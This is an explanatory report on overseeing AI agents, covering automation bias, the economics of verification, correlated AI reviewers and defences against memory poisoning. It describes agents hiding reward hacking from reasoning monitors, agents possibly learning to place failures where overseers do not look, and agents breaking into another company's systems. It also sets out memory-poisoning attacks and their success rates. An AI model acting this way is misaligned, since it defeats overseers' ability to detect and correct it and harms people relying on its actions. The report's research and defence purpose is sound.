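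Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, probably contributes to such failures. An agent can also sway people when several options are reasonable. In a randomised trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, and they went along with the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. The researchers had chosen that option at random, so the agreement cannot mean that the analysts had independently reached the same view. Each choice may be reasonable, but if thousands of firms use the same agent, their decisions may all lean the same way even though a different person approved each one.

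### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these failures will get worse with time, because "oversight degrades the overseer." They start from a 1983 observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

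Agents add to the problem because their users have to pursue their own goals while also judging a fast stream of plans, tool calls and explanations. Under that load, people fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over months or years, users also do less of the underlying work themselves, so experts lose skills and beginners may never acquire them.

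Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more of those summaries, which make careless approval easier still. An agent that could predict what its overseer would not inspect might learn to put its failures there.

Experiments with agents provide direct evidence of approval fatigue and automation bias. The evidence that overseeing agents causes lasting skill loss is weaker, since much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from users' own accounts or from other activities. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that they became worse at supervision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, frequent users of agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than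 infrequent users, but the study was too small and short to detect a slow decline. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a potential problem and did not test it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because with a search engine they evaluate results, whereas with an agent they authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing.

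### How experienced users change their oversight

Some users seem to be adapting by replacing one form of oversight with another. In Anthropic's field study of Claude Code, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of the agent's turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones, which suggests that experienced users weren't just paying less attention. Anthropic interprets the pattern as new users having little need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

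This is good evidence that oversight changes form, but it does not show that the new form is safer. Anthropic counted interruptions, but a user may interrupt to add a detail or because the agent is slow. Experienced users may also give the agent different work. Anthropic noted that manual approval was the default when it collected the data, so part of the change may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences.

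Users also judge some requests more critically than others. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were presumably harmless but not what the user wanted. Even so, people were using their judgement on plans, which are easier to compare with one's own goals than a single line of code.

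An organisation could therefore ask people to approve plans, let them interrupt routine work, and require approval of individual actions only when they are irreversible. Interruption comes too late for an action that takes effect within a second. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though an automated check now handles most requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, and need not increase it whenever the agent becomes more capable.

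Adding overseers helps less if each sees only part of the evidence. Before OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, several teams had noticed different signs of trouble. Singh (2026) argues in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that somebody must combine such findings and have the authority to stop the work.

### Which design changes help?

Better displays have so far improved people's speed and confidence more than their ability to detect errors. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people an agent's finished work in three formats. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants judged only 39% of the wrong answers correctly, and they often explained that the process looked reasonable. They judged 52% correctly with a text summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the requirements the answer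 had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

The third study compared the original interface with a new one that included the list of requirements and assumptions. Twelve new participants each judged four answers in each interface, two right and two wrong. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) with the original to 77% (37 of 48) with the new one.

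The published averages imply that even this small gain did not come from finding more errors. With each interface, participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers. The two extra correct judgements came from participants mistakenly rejecting fewer right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even when the agent was wrong, which may have reassured them. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real improvement in detection.

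Feedback on people's own mistakes looks more promising. Halfway through *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They got better at recognising defects that their checks exposed, though they did not check more often, and their average confidence barely changed. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

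A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this only suggestive because the second group had just six people.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many other changes. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's, which should reduce its influence on them. They could judge related actions as a batch, take regular breaks, and sometimes do the work without AI to keep up their skills. The person who approves the work should not gain from its approval. These ideas draw on research in aviation, medicine and other fields, but few have been tested in trials with people overseeing agents. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike designs that make them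 rely less on AI, so companies may be reluctant to adopt them.

Responsibility has to change along with the design. Passi and Singh warn that overseers can become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had no real chance to prevent. They recommend that employers give overseers time, training and explicit authority to halt an agent, and count oversight as part of the job.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. The researchers acknowledge that managers could misuse the results to monitor staff. But planted errors would give an organisation an estimate of its reviewers' catch rate, and without that estimate it cannot tell whether they are stopping most of the harmful actions or hardly any.

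## Can checking keep up with what AI systems produce?

Verification means checking that an output, an action or a safety claim is correct. It can keep up with AI systems where a program can do the checking, but it tends to fall behind where it requires expert judgement or years of waiting. Other AI models can do some of that work, although they often miss the same errors.

Some of the work the insurer's agent does is much harder to check than the rest. A program can confirm in milliseconds that a new date of birth is a real date, but finding out whether a customer has moved house takes a phone call. If the agent also recommends which drivers to insure, the company learns whether the advice was good only when claims come in, perhaps years later, and even then it may mistake bad luck for bad advice.

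### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs are among the easiest things to check if someone writes them in a formal language for a proof checker such as Lean. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The kernel, the part of the software that confirms this, is small enough for experts to inspect closely, even if the proof is enormous. A false step fails the check, so the proof can come from any source, including an unreliable AI system.

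As a safeguard, engineers can require an AI system that writes software to supply a proof that each program never changes files outside its own folder, and they can set up the computer to block any program without such a proof. The check works equally well however capable the AI system is.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Suppose the only formal requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because nobody wrote down that the output must contain the original items. Many important requirements are also hard to formalise. Nobody knows how to write "this advice is good for the patient" in a form a proof checker can use.

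Celik and Al-Hashimi make a similar point in *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A computer can check the proof against the statement, but mathematicians must judge whether the statement captures the intended problem and what the result adds to their understanding. The exact wording matters because, as Live Science reported in September 2026, the proof concerns fluids under a smooth outside force, and a fluid with no such force needs a different statement and proof.

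A month later, while mathematicians were still working through that manuscript, OpenAI released more than 700 others covering 372 families of problems. The new manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI has since revised or withdrawn some of them.

### What makes checking expensive?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, published in February, built an economic model around the difference between doing work and checking it. For each task, they compare two costs. The first is the cost to automate:

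*cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)*

A task is complex if success depends on many subtle factors that are costly to measure, as in business strategy. Available knowledge includes public information and a company's private data. As computing power and knowledge grow, the cost falls for every task.

The cost to verify depends on people:

*cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known ÷ expert's experience*

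A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while it may take years to learn whether an investment in a start-up was a good one. Experts can often check faster because they can predict how something will turn out without waiting, but they are also expensive. If one expert is twice as fast as another and charges three times as much per hour, the check costs 50% more.

In the model, a company automates a task when that costs less than paying a person to do it. It can afford to verify the result when the check costs less than a set budget, which depends on what the task is worth. These two conditions divide all work into four zones. The numbers below are invented to show how the zones relate, for an economy with 100 equally important tasks:

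| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Tasks now | Tasks if all automation becomes cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 40 | 60 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 25 | 40 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 15 | 0 |

In this example, the verifiable share (the share of tasks in the safe industrial zone) rises from 40% to 60% because automation becomes cheap enough for 20 more tasks that people could already afford to check. It cannot rise further unless checking also becomes cheaper. Meanwhile, the number of tasks that companies can automate but cannot afford to check grows from 25 to 40.

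Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. They expect it to widen as computing power outpaces human experience. But the gap can understate the problem. In the "now" column it is only 5 tasks (65 − 60), even though 25 are in the runaway risk zone. The gap is smaller because it also subtracts the 20 artisan tasks, which people can check but AI cannot yet do cheaply. The size of the runaway risk zone is a better measure.

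### Why a company may skip the check

A company that deploys an unchecked agent keeps the savings, while other people may bear much of the harm. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of tasks and each error does €2,000 of damage, for an average of €20 per task. A check costs €5 per task and catches 90% of errors, so it prevents an average of €18 of damage per task. The net gain to society from checking is €13 per task.

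But if customers and other companies bear 90% of the damage, each check saves the company that pays for it only €1.80, leaving a net loss of €3.20. Checking would save the company money only if it bore more than about 28% of the damage. A competitor that skips the check can also charge less, which makes it harder for the company to keep checking.

Catalini and colleagues call the damage to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the output looks useful while the risk builds up unseen. Their main remedy is liability rules that make companies pay for more of the harm. Their model also assumes that unchecked work produces no value. This is too strong, since much unchecked work is correct, but their argument about incentives does not depend on it.

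Like Mitchell and colleagues, they expect fewer beginners to become experts as AI takes over routine work, which would leave fewer people able to check what AI produces. They cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. This finding is evidence of fewer entry-level jobs, but not yet of a shortage of experts. Experts' corrections also become training data for systems that may replace those experts. This could weaken human expertise, but it could also let machines do more of the checking.

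### Does checking have to take human time?

The prediction that people will become the bottleneck rests partly on how the model defines verification. Once a program can perform a check, such as a software test, that check counts as ordinary execution, so verification includes only the checks that still need people. The practical question is how much checking that will be, and the model alone isn't enough to answer it.

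Some checks have already been automated. Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, for example, blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Catalini and colleagues expect better monitoring tools to help by condensing an agent's behaviour into signals that experts can read quickly.

People can also estimate how reliable an agent is by checking a random sample of its outputs. If an inspector examines 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. This holds whether the agent produced 10,000 outputs or 10 million, so inspectors need not check more as the volume of work grows. But sampling works badly for rare disasters. If one action in 100,000 would destroy a database, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it.

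In software, human attention is still scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 people who had reviewed code and collects earlier findings about proposed changes written by AI. One study of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Another found that many AI-generated proposals received no review. Of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 118 had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

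The reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed wanted each change to have a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence beyond automatic tests and a named person who would maintain it, but they did not object to AI-written code as such. Verification still takes work under these conditions, but more of it falls to the person who submits the code, who can often do it more easily than a stranger can.

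### Verification debt in software

When people rely on AI output before checking it, they take on what Celik and Al-Hashimi call "verification debt", the checking that someone must still do before the work is safe to use. The debt exists even if the output turns out to be correct. A speculative idea creates no debt while everyone treats it as speculative, but it does once someone designs an experiment around it. Each further step that depends on the idea makes a mistake more serious and harder to trace.

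Celik and Al-Hashimi propose keeping a map of which claims depend on which, who has checked each one, and when. Before important decisions, a named person would have to get the remaining claims checked or openly accept that they are unchecked. They don't suggest checking everything, which would halt research. Their proposal is a commentary, and they haven't yet shown that researchers would keep such a map up to date.

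Software provides the best large-scale evidence of problems that enter a shared product and stay there. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that five AI coding assistants contributed to 6,299 public GitHub projects. They ran standard analysis programs on the code before and after each commit. They attributed an issue to the commit if it appeared only afterwards and on a line the commit had changed, then checked whether it remained in the project's latest version.

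Liu and colleagues found that 27,677 commits, or 9.1%, introduced at least one issue. These commits introduced 484,366 issues in total, an average of 17.5 each. Most of the issues (89.3%) were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but may not break anything. Another 6.0% could make the program fail, and 4.7% concerned security. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version.

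Some of these issues also make other errors harder to find. The most common single problem, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches nearly any kind of error in the same way. In one example, Claude Code wrote file-loading code that would ignore every failure and continue without a message. The project's maintainers fixed it within hours. In another project, a missing definition that would crash part of the program remained for 42 days.

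The share of issues that survived did not fall steadily with age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This may mean that maintainers fix many issues soon after they appear and leave the rest unfixed, although the older and newer issues also come from different mixes of projects.

These figures don't show that AI writes worse code than people do, because that would require the same measurements for human-written commits. AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. When Liu and colleagues checked 99 of the reported issues by hand, about one in seven was a false alarm, so maintainers may have been right to ignore some of the surviving issues.

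Even so, widely available programs can detect every kind of issue in the count. More than a fifth of the issues still remained, so these checks help only if someone runs them and acts on the results. The count also leaves out defects that such programs cannot detect, such as the billing code that ignored refunds in *Looks Fine to Me*.

### When AI checks AI

If people have too little time, companies can use one AI model to check another's work. How much a second checker adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same error 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the misses are correlated, the formula is:

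*share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)*

Here *p* is the share of errors each checker misses, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for checkers that always miss the same errors. With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%, compared with 1% for independent checkers. The second checker catches only 45% of the errors the first one missed, instead of 90%. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share that gets through, from 1% to 1.9%.

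Checkers will inevitably miss some of the same errors, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. But AI models may share more blind spots than people do, since developers train them on similar data. Copies of one model probably share even more, which may be why a second copy did not help with dates in Huyut's simulated bank. Models may also favour their own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models tested by the research group Epoch AI preferred their own output to better human work.

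Scientific peer review allows a more detailed comparison of human and AI checkers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human reviewers had written some of the reviews when the papers were first submitted, and three AI models wrote the others. The scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, significant and well supported.

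Of the criticisms made by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 60.0% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About 26% of the issues they raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned.

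Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms per paper, which favours them in the comparison. They averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8, and a reviewer who gives only a few strong points should score higher than one who also lists minor ones. But the three models are well behind those now available, so current AI reviewers may do better.

Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of the issues they raised, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. The three AI models came from different companies, so buying a checker from another supplier does not make it independent. However, the models shared the same software and instructions, which may explain part of the overlap. Kim and colleagues also found 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that the human reviewers did not share, including poor knowledge of a subfield's usual methods and losing track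 of details across long papers.

The 21% figure doesn't fit the formula above because it measures overlap in what reviewers noticed, and the formula requires overlap in what they missed. Planted errors, already suggested for testing human reviewers, could be used to measure shared misses directly. The results do support using AI reviewers alongside people instead of in place of them, since each group found problems the other missed.

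### Judging research

AI has more trouble checking work when nobody can measure the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this in August with proposals for AI safety research. Models had to choose which of two proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%.

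To get reliable labels, researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% at first. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues used the revised scores and kept only judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. It reached 77% when they also kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. So the benchmark consists of the clearer cases, and the 77% is weak evidence of how well people agree on close ones.

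Almost all the models scored close to chance, though with only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. General progress in AI does not seem to have improved scores on this test much. The test itself might partly explain the result, since the models may have given too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it started from. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

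TASTE also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. *TasteVal* (2026) used experiments with measurable outcomes instead, and the best model beat the expert baseline. This suggests that a model's weakness on TASTE may not extend to all research judgement. However, the two tests cover different kinds of research, so the results don't show that models have better judgement than the TASTE researchers.

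Whether results can be measured matters for plans to have AI do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents succeeded, but public benchmarks for those failures already existed. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people must still decide which measures are worth improving and whether a method will keep working on more capable models. If AI speeds up only the measurable part of safety research, those decisions could take up a growing share of researchers' time.

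### When training spoils a check

A check can also lose its value if a developer trains the AI system to pass it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking, which means using a shortcut to get a high score instead of doing the task properly. If training penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts, the model may stop mentioning them but still take them.

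Google found evidence of this in a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cases in which the model did not mention the hack rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

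Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and that the signs of hacking in its solutions track the true number. About 89 of those hacks would have been visible in its reasoning and 11 hidden. By the end there would be 126 hacks, with about 80 visible in the reasoning and 46 hidden. Someone reading only the reasoning would think hacking had fallen by about 10%, when it had risen by 26%.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less open about hacking, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

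*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same problem could arise with AI reviewers. If a developer rewards a model whenever an AI reviewer approves its work, the model may learn to produce errors that this reviewer misses. The developer then needs another check that is not used in training and does not miss the same errors.

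## What happens when an agent's memory is wrong or corrupted?

An agent that stores a wrong fact can act on it weeks later, when the source document is gone and the new request looks ordinary. Checking the agent's work may not catch the mistake, because a payment can be correct except for the account number, which the agent retrieved from memory. The damage depends largely on what the surrounding software lets the agent do based on a memory, and on how many other agents use the same memory store.

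Memory integrity means that an agent's stored information is accurate, current, of known origin and not tampered with. Provenance is the record of where that information came from.

### From a document to an action

A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the software around it saves text and later adds it to the model's input. Suppose the insurer's agent reads an email in March that gives a new bank account for a garage, and writes a note with the number. The software periodically merges notes on the same topic and keeps the newest value. In April a clerk asks the agent to pay the garage, the software retrieves the merged note, and the agent pays the account in it. Some systems delete notes after a set period, which limits how long a bad note stays in memory but also removes good ones.

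If the email was a fraud, the money goes to a thief. By April the note may look like the agent's own knowledge, because the sender's name was lost as the note was rewritten and merged. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for cases where an agent reuses harmful content after a summary has transformed it.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory by the stages of memory handling they covered. Of these, 269 covered retrieval, 87 covered checking an entry before use, 66 covered forgetting, and 27 covered undoing a bad entry's effects. The counts depend on the paper's own classification, but they suggest that researchers have worked much more on helping agents remember than on controlling how memories affect what agents do.

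### Stale, mistaken and malicious entries

A stale entry was true when the agent stored it but is now out of date, like the account the garage used until February. A mistaken entry was wrong from the start, but by accident. The agent may have misread a digit, or a summary of "pay within 30 days unless the claim is disputed" may have left out the exception. A malicious entry is one that somebody planted.

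Recording where each memory entry came from helps most against malicious entries, which usually come from outside documents. It helps less with stale entries, which may come from reliable sources, unless the record includes a date. It may not help at all with a mistake the agent made while summarising a trusted document.

### Do larger models rely less on stale facts?

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In some tasks the model had only the stored note, and in others it also saw a current, authoritative source, such as a calendar entry with the right meeting room. The table gives the share of answers that followed the outdated note.

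| Situation | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated note, no current source | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Outdated note beside a current source | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same, with the note made to look newer (most persuasive version) | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The first row is weak evidence about the models' judgement, because following the note is reasonable when there is no other source. But it shows that using a larger model gives no protection if nobody updates the store. When the models could also see a current source, the larger ones ignored a plain outdated note but were the most easily misled by one with a false date. They read dates more accurately, and a date just one day later than the current source's was enough to mislead them.

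An old fact can get a false, more recent date by accident, without an attacker, if merging puts it into a new note.

Showing the source and date of each item raised accuracy from 41% to 95% for the largest model, but only from 49% to 79% for the smallest. Removing the outdated item before the model received it gave all four model sizes an accuracy of at least 95%. When software can determine which value is current, using it to resolve the conflict is therefore safer than leaving the choice to the model.

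These models are far smaller than those companies now use as agents, and they read fixed text instead of using a real memory system. The study is good evidence that increasing model size does not automatically fix the problem, but it can't show how today's leading models behave.

### Harm from combinations

Checking each entry before saving it can miss entries that look harmless separately but cause harm together. Suppose the insurer's memory contains one entry identifying a garage as a trusted partner and another exempting trusted partners' claims from inspection. If the first entry is false, the agent will pass that garage's claims without inspection, but a checker who sees only that entry has little reason to worry about it.

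Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, measured this problem with 1,227 test cases and ten models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The figures are the share of cases in which planted memory produced the answer the attacker wanted:

| What the attacker plants | No defence | Consistency check before saving | Several defences together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful entry | 45% | 5% | 4% |
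| Several entries, harmless one by one | 52% | 23% | 12% |
| An entry that matters only in a certain situation | 77% | 28% | 14% |

To confirm that the combination was doing the damage, Gao and colleagues removed entries and measured how much the answer changed:

*interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both*

If the harm needs both entries, removing either one restores the right answer, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each entry separately causes half the harm, the interaction is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The combination attacks averaged 0.18, which is positive but well below 1.

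Nobody can check every combination of entries in advance. A memory with 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Checking at retrieval is more practical, because an agent that retrieves five entries for a task creates only ten pairs to check. One method, which gave less weight to retrieved entries from unreliable sources, cut the success rate of combination attacks from 52% to 17%. It barely helped against attacks that used single entries (44% still succeeded) or dormant ones (72%), so a company would need checks both before and during retrieval.

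Without a defence, planted memory changed GPT-5's answers in 67% of cases and the older GPT-4o's in 55%, so newer models were not clearly safer here.

### What provenance labels achieve and cost

Software can restrict what memory entries from outside may be used for, instead of judging whether each entry looks harmful. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, November 2026) measured how well this protects an agent and what its drawbacks are. Six current models each acted as a back-office assistant that handled payments, billing contacts and reports for invented companies over 60 simulated sessions.

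In each run, the user stated 20 details directly. Another 15 genuine details and 30 planted items appeared only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email. Some planted items contradicted the user, some filled in a detail the user had never given, and some were instructions for the agent to take an extra action. A request that depended on the same topic followed 1 to 40 sessions later. Each model completed five runs, for a total of 150 planted items.

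Motwani compared three arrangements. In the first, memory had no defence. In the second, the software labelled each entry trusted if it came from the user and untrusted if it came from a document, and showed the model the label. In the third, the software also enforced rules that the model could not override. The software kept trusted and untrusted entries apart when merging, stopped untrusted memories from starting actions, and asked the user before using an untrusted value in a payment or data transfer.

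The first three columns of figures below show the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. The last three show the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user, in separate runs with no attacker.

| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: labels | Attacks: enforcement | Completed: no defence | Completed: labels | Completed: enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
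| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Most of the difference between undefended models arose when they read the documents. Llama saved every planted item, while Haiku saved 6%. The other five models together saved something from 12% of the bluntly worded planted documents but 53% of the plainly worded ones, so whether they saved planted content depended partly on its wording, which an attacker controls.

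When both a trusted and an untrusted entry were available and a model used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. When only untrusted entries were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku acted on them in none of 566 cases, while Terra did in 145 of 214 and Llama in 347 of 349. Enforcement added almost no security for the first three models. But a company may not know in advance whether its model will act on untrusted entries, and an update could change that.

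With enforcement, planted items succeeded only when the simulated user approved a bad request. When this user approved one bad request in ten, 5% of attacks on Llama succeeded. When the user approved one in two, 15% did. The success rate stayed well below half partly because the rules had already blocked planted items that contradicted the user or demanded extra actions. Real people may be less careful, since Anthropic's paid testers let through about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. But the simulated user in the Llama tests faced only about ten confirmations per 100 tasks, each showing where the value came from, which might make approval fatigue less severe.

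Every model needed the user for the same share of requests because of how Motwani built the tasks. Each of the 15 genuine outside details required one exchange with the user the first time the agent needed it for an action, and the software then stored the user's answer as trusted. The agent therefore needed the user for 15 of the 105 requests with a known right answer, or about 14%, and did not need the user for the other 86%. If it had handled ten times as many requests with the same 15 details, it would in principle have needed the user for only 1.4% of them. The share would not fall this way for an agent that keeps meeting new suppliers.

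Labels without enforcement burdened the careful models more, because merging combined the user's answers with untrusted notes. The merged note counted as untrusted and expired after 20 sessions, so the model asked the user again. Between 42% and 52% of the exchanges that Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku had with the user were about something the user had already told them.

These results have large caveats. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better against the first two arrangements. The tasks were synthetic, and the software found memories by exact topic, while real systems usually search for similar text, which gives attackers another means of attack. The simulated user also knew every right answer, whereas a real clerk might look up the account number in the same fraudulent email. Motwani does not treat the results as a ranking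 of models.

### What the guarantees cover

Enforcement works only if untrusted information stays labelled as untrusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways the information can lose that label: the agent rewrites it in its own words, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted entries agree and look like independent confirmation.

Louck proposes limiting what a memory may cause the agent to do based on where the memory came from. The software records the channel through which each entry arrived and ignores any statement in the entry about itself. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted entry is also untrusted. The agent can use an untrusted value in a payment only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user authorises that exact payment.

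In tests on eight models, attacks that disguised their origin succeeded 68% of the time, both without a defence and with software that scored how trustworthy the content looked. None succeeded when the content's authority was bound to its origin, and the agents still carried out every legitimate action that had two confirmations. Louck designed both the defence and the main benchmark, but the defence also blocked all 1,152 attempts using four attacks published by other researchers.

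Louck also used a program to check the rules in all 3,270 reachable states of a simplified system with three memory slots and at most two sessions. No untrusted entry caused a consequential action without the required confirmation. A further argument, partly done by hand, extends this result towards systems of any size.

The guarantee assumes that the software identifies each channel correctly and that the confirming sources are independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two of those sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. The guarantee does not stop untrusted memory from slanting an answer that a person then reads, and it does not cover memory shared by several agents. It also does not address honest errors from trusted channels, so a user's outdated instruction keeps its full authority.

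Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, restrict what the agent can see as well as what it can do. The model that plans the work receives a placeholder instead of untrusted text, and the software releases the text only after a person or another model approves it. Jiang and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify two properties of this design, for runs of any length:

- Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or approved, character for character, for that tool.
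- Hidden memory can affect the agent only through what the approval screen displays. For two runs with the same starting point, user input and random choices:

*same displays in both runs ⟹ same behaviour in both runs*

Neither property ensures that approved information is true, or that the values in an action were approved together. Suppose a clerk approves a garage's account for a €200 payment, and later approves €20,000 for a payment to someone else. The rules would then let the agent send €20,000 to the garage without asking again, because the clerk has approved both values for the payment tool. Louck's authorisations each apply to only one payment, which prevents this but means the agent has to ask more often. Both proofs are about a formal description of the system, so someone still has to make sure that the working software matches it.

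### When does a bad memory become a systemic risk?

A wrong entry in one agent's private memory mostly damages that agent's own work. But when agents share a memory store, one agent's corrupted entry can reach every agent that reads from the store, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026).

A shared memory store can make all the agents that use it fail together, even when it doesn't raise the expected harm. Suppose 200 agents have separate memories, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a particular wrong entry. On average two agents will be wrong, and the chance that all 200 are is practically zero. If they instead share one store with the same 1% chance, the average is still two, but there is a 99% chance that no agent is wrong and a 1% chance that all 200 are.

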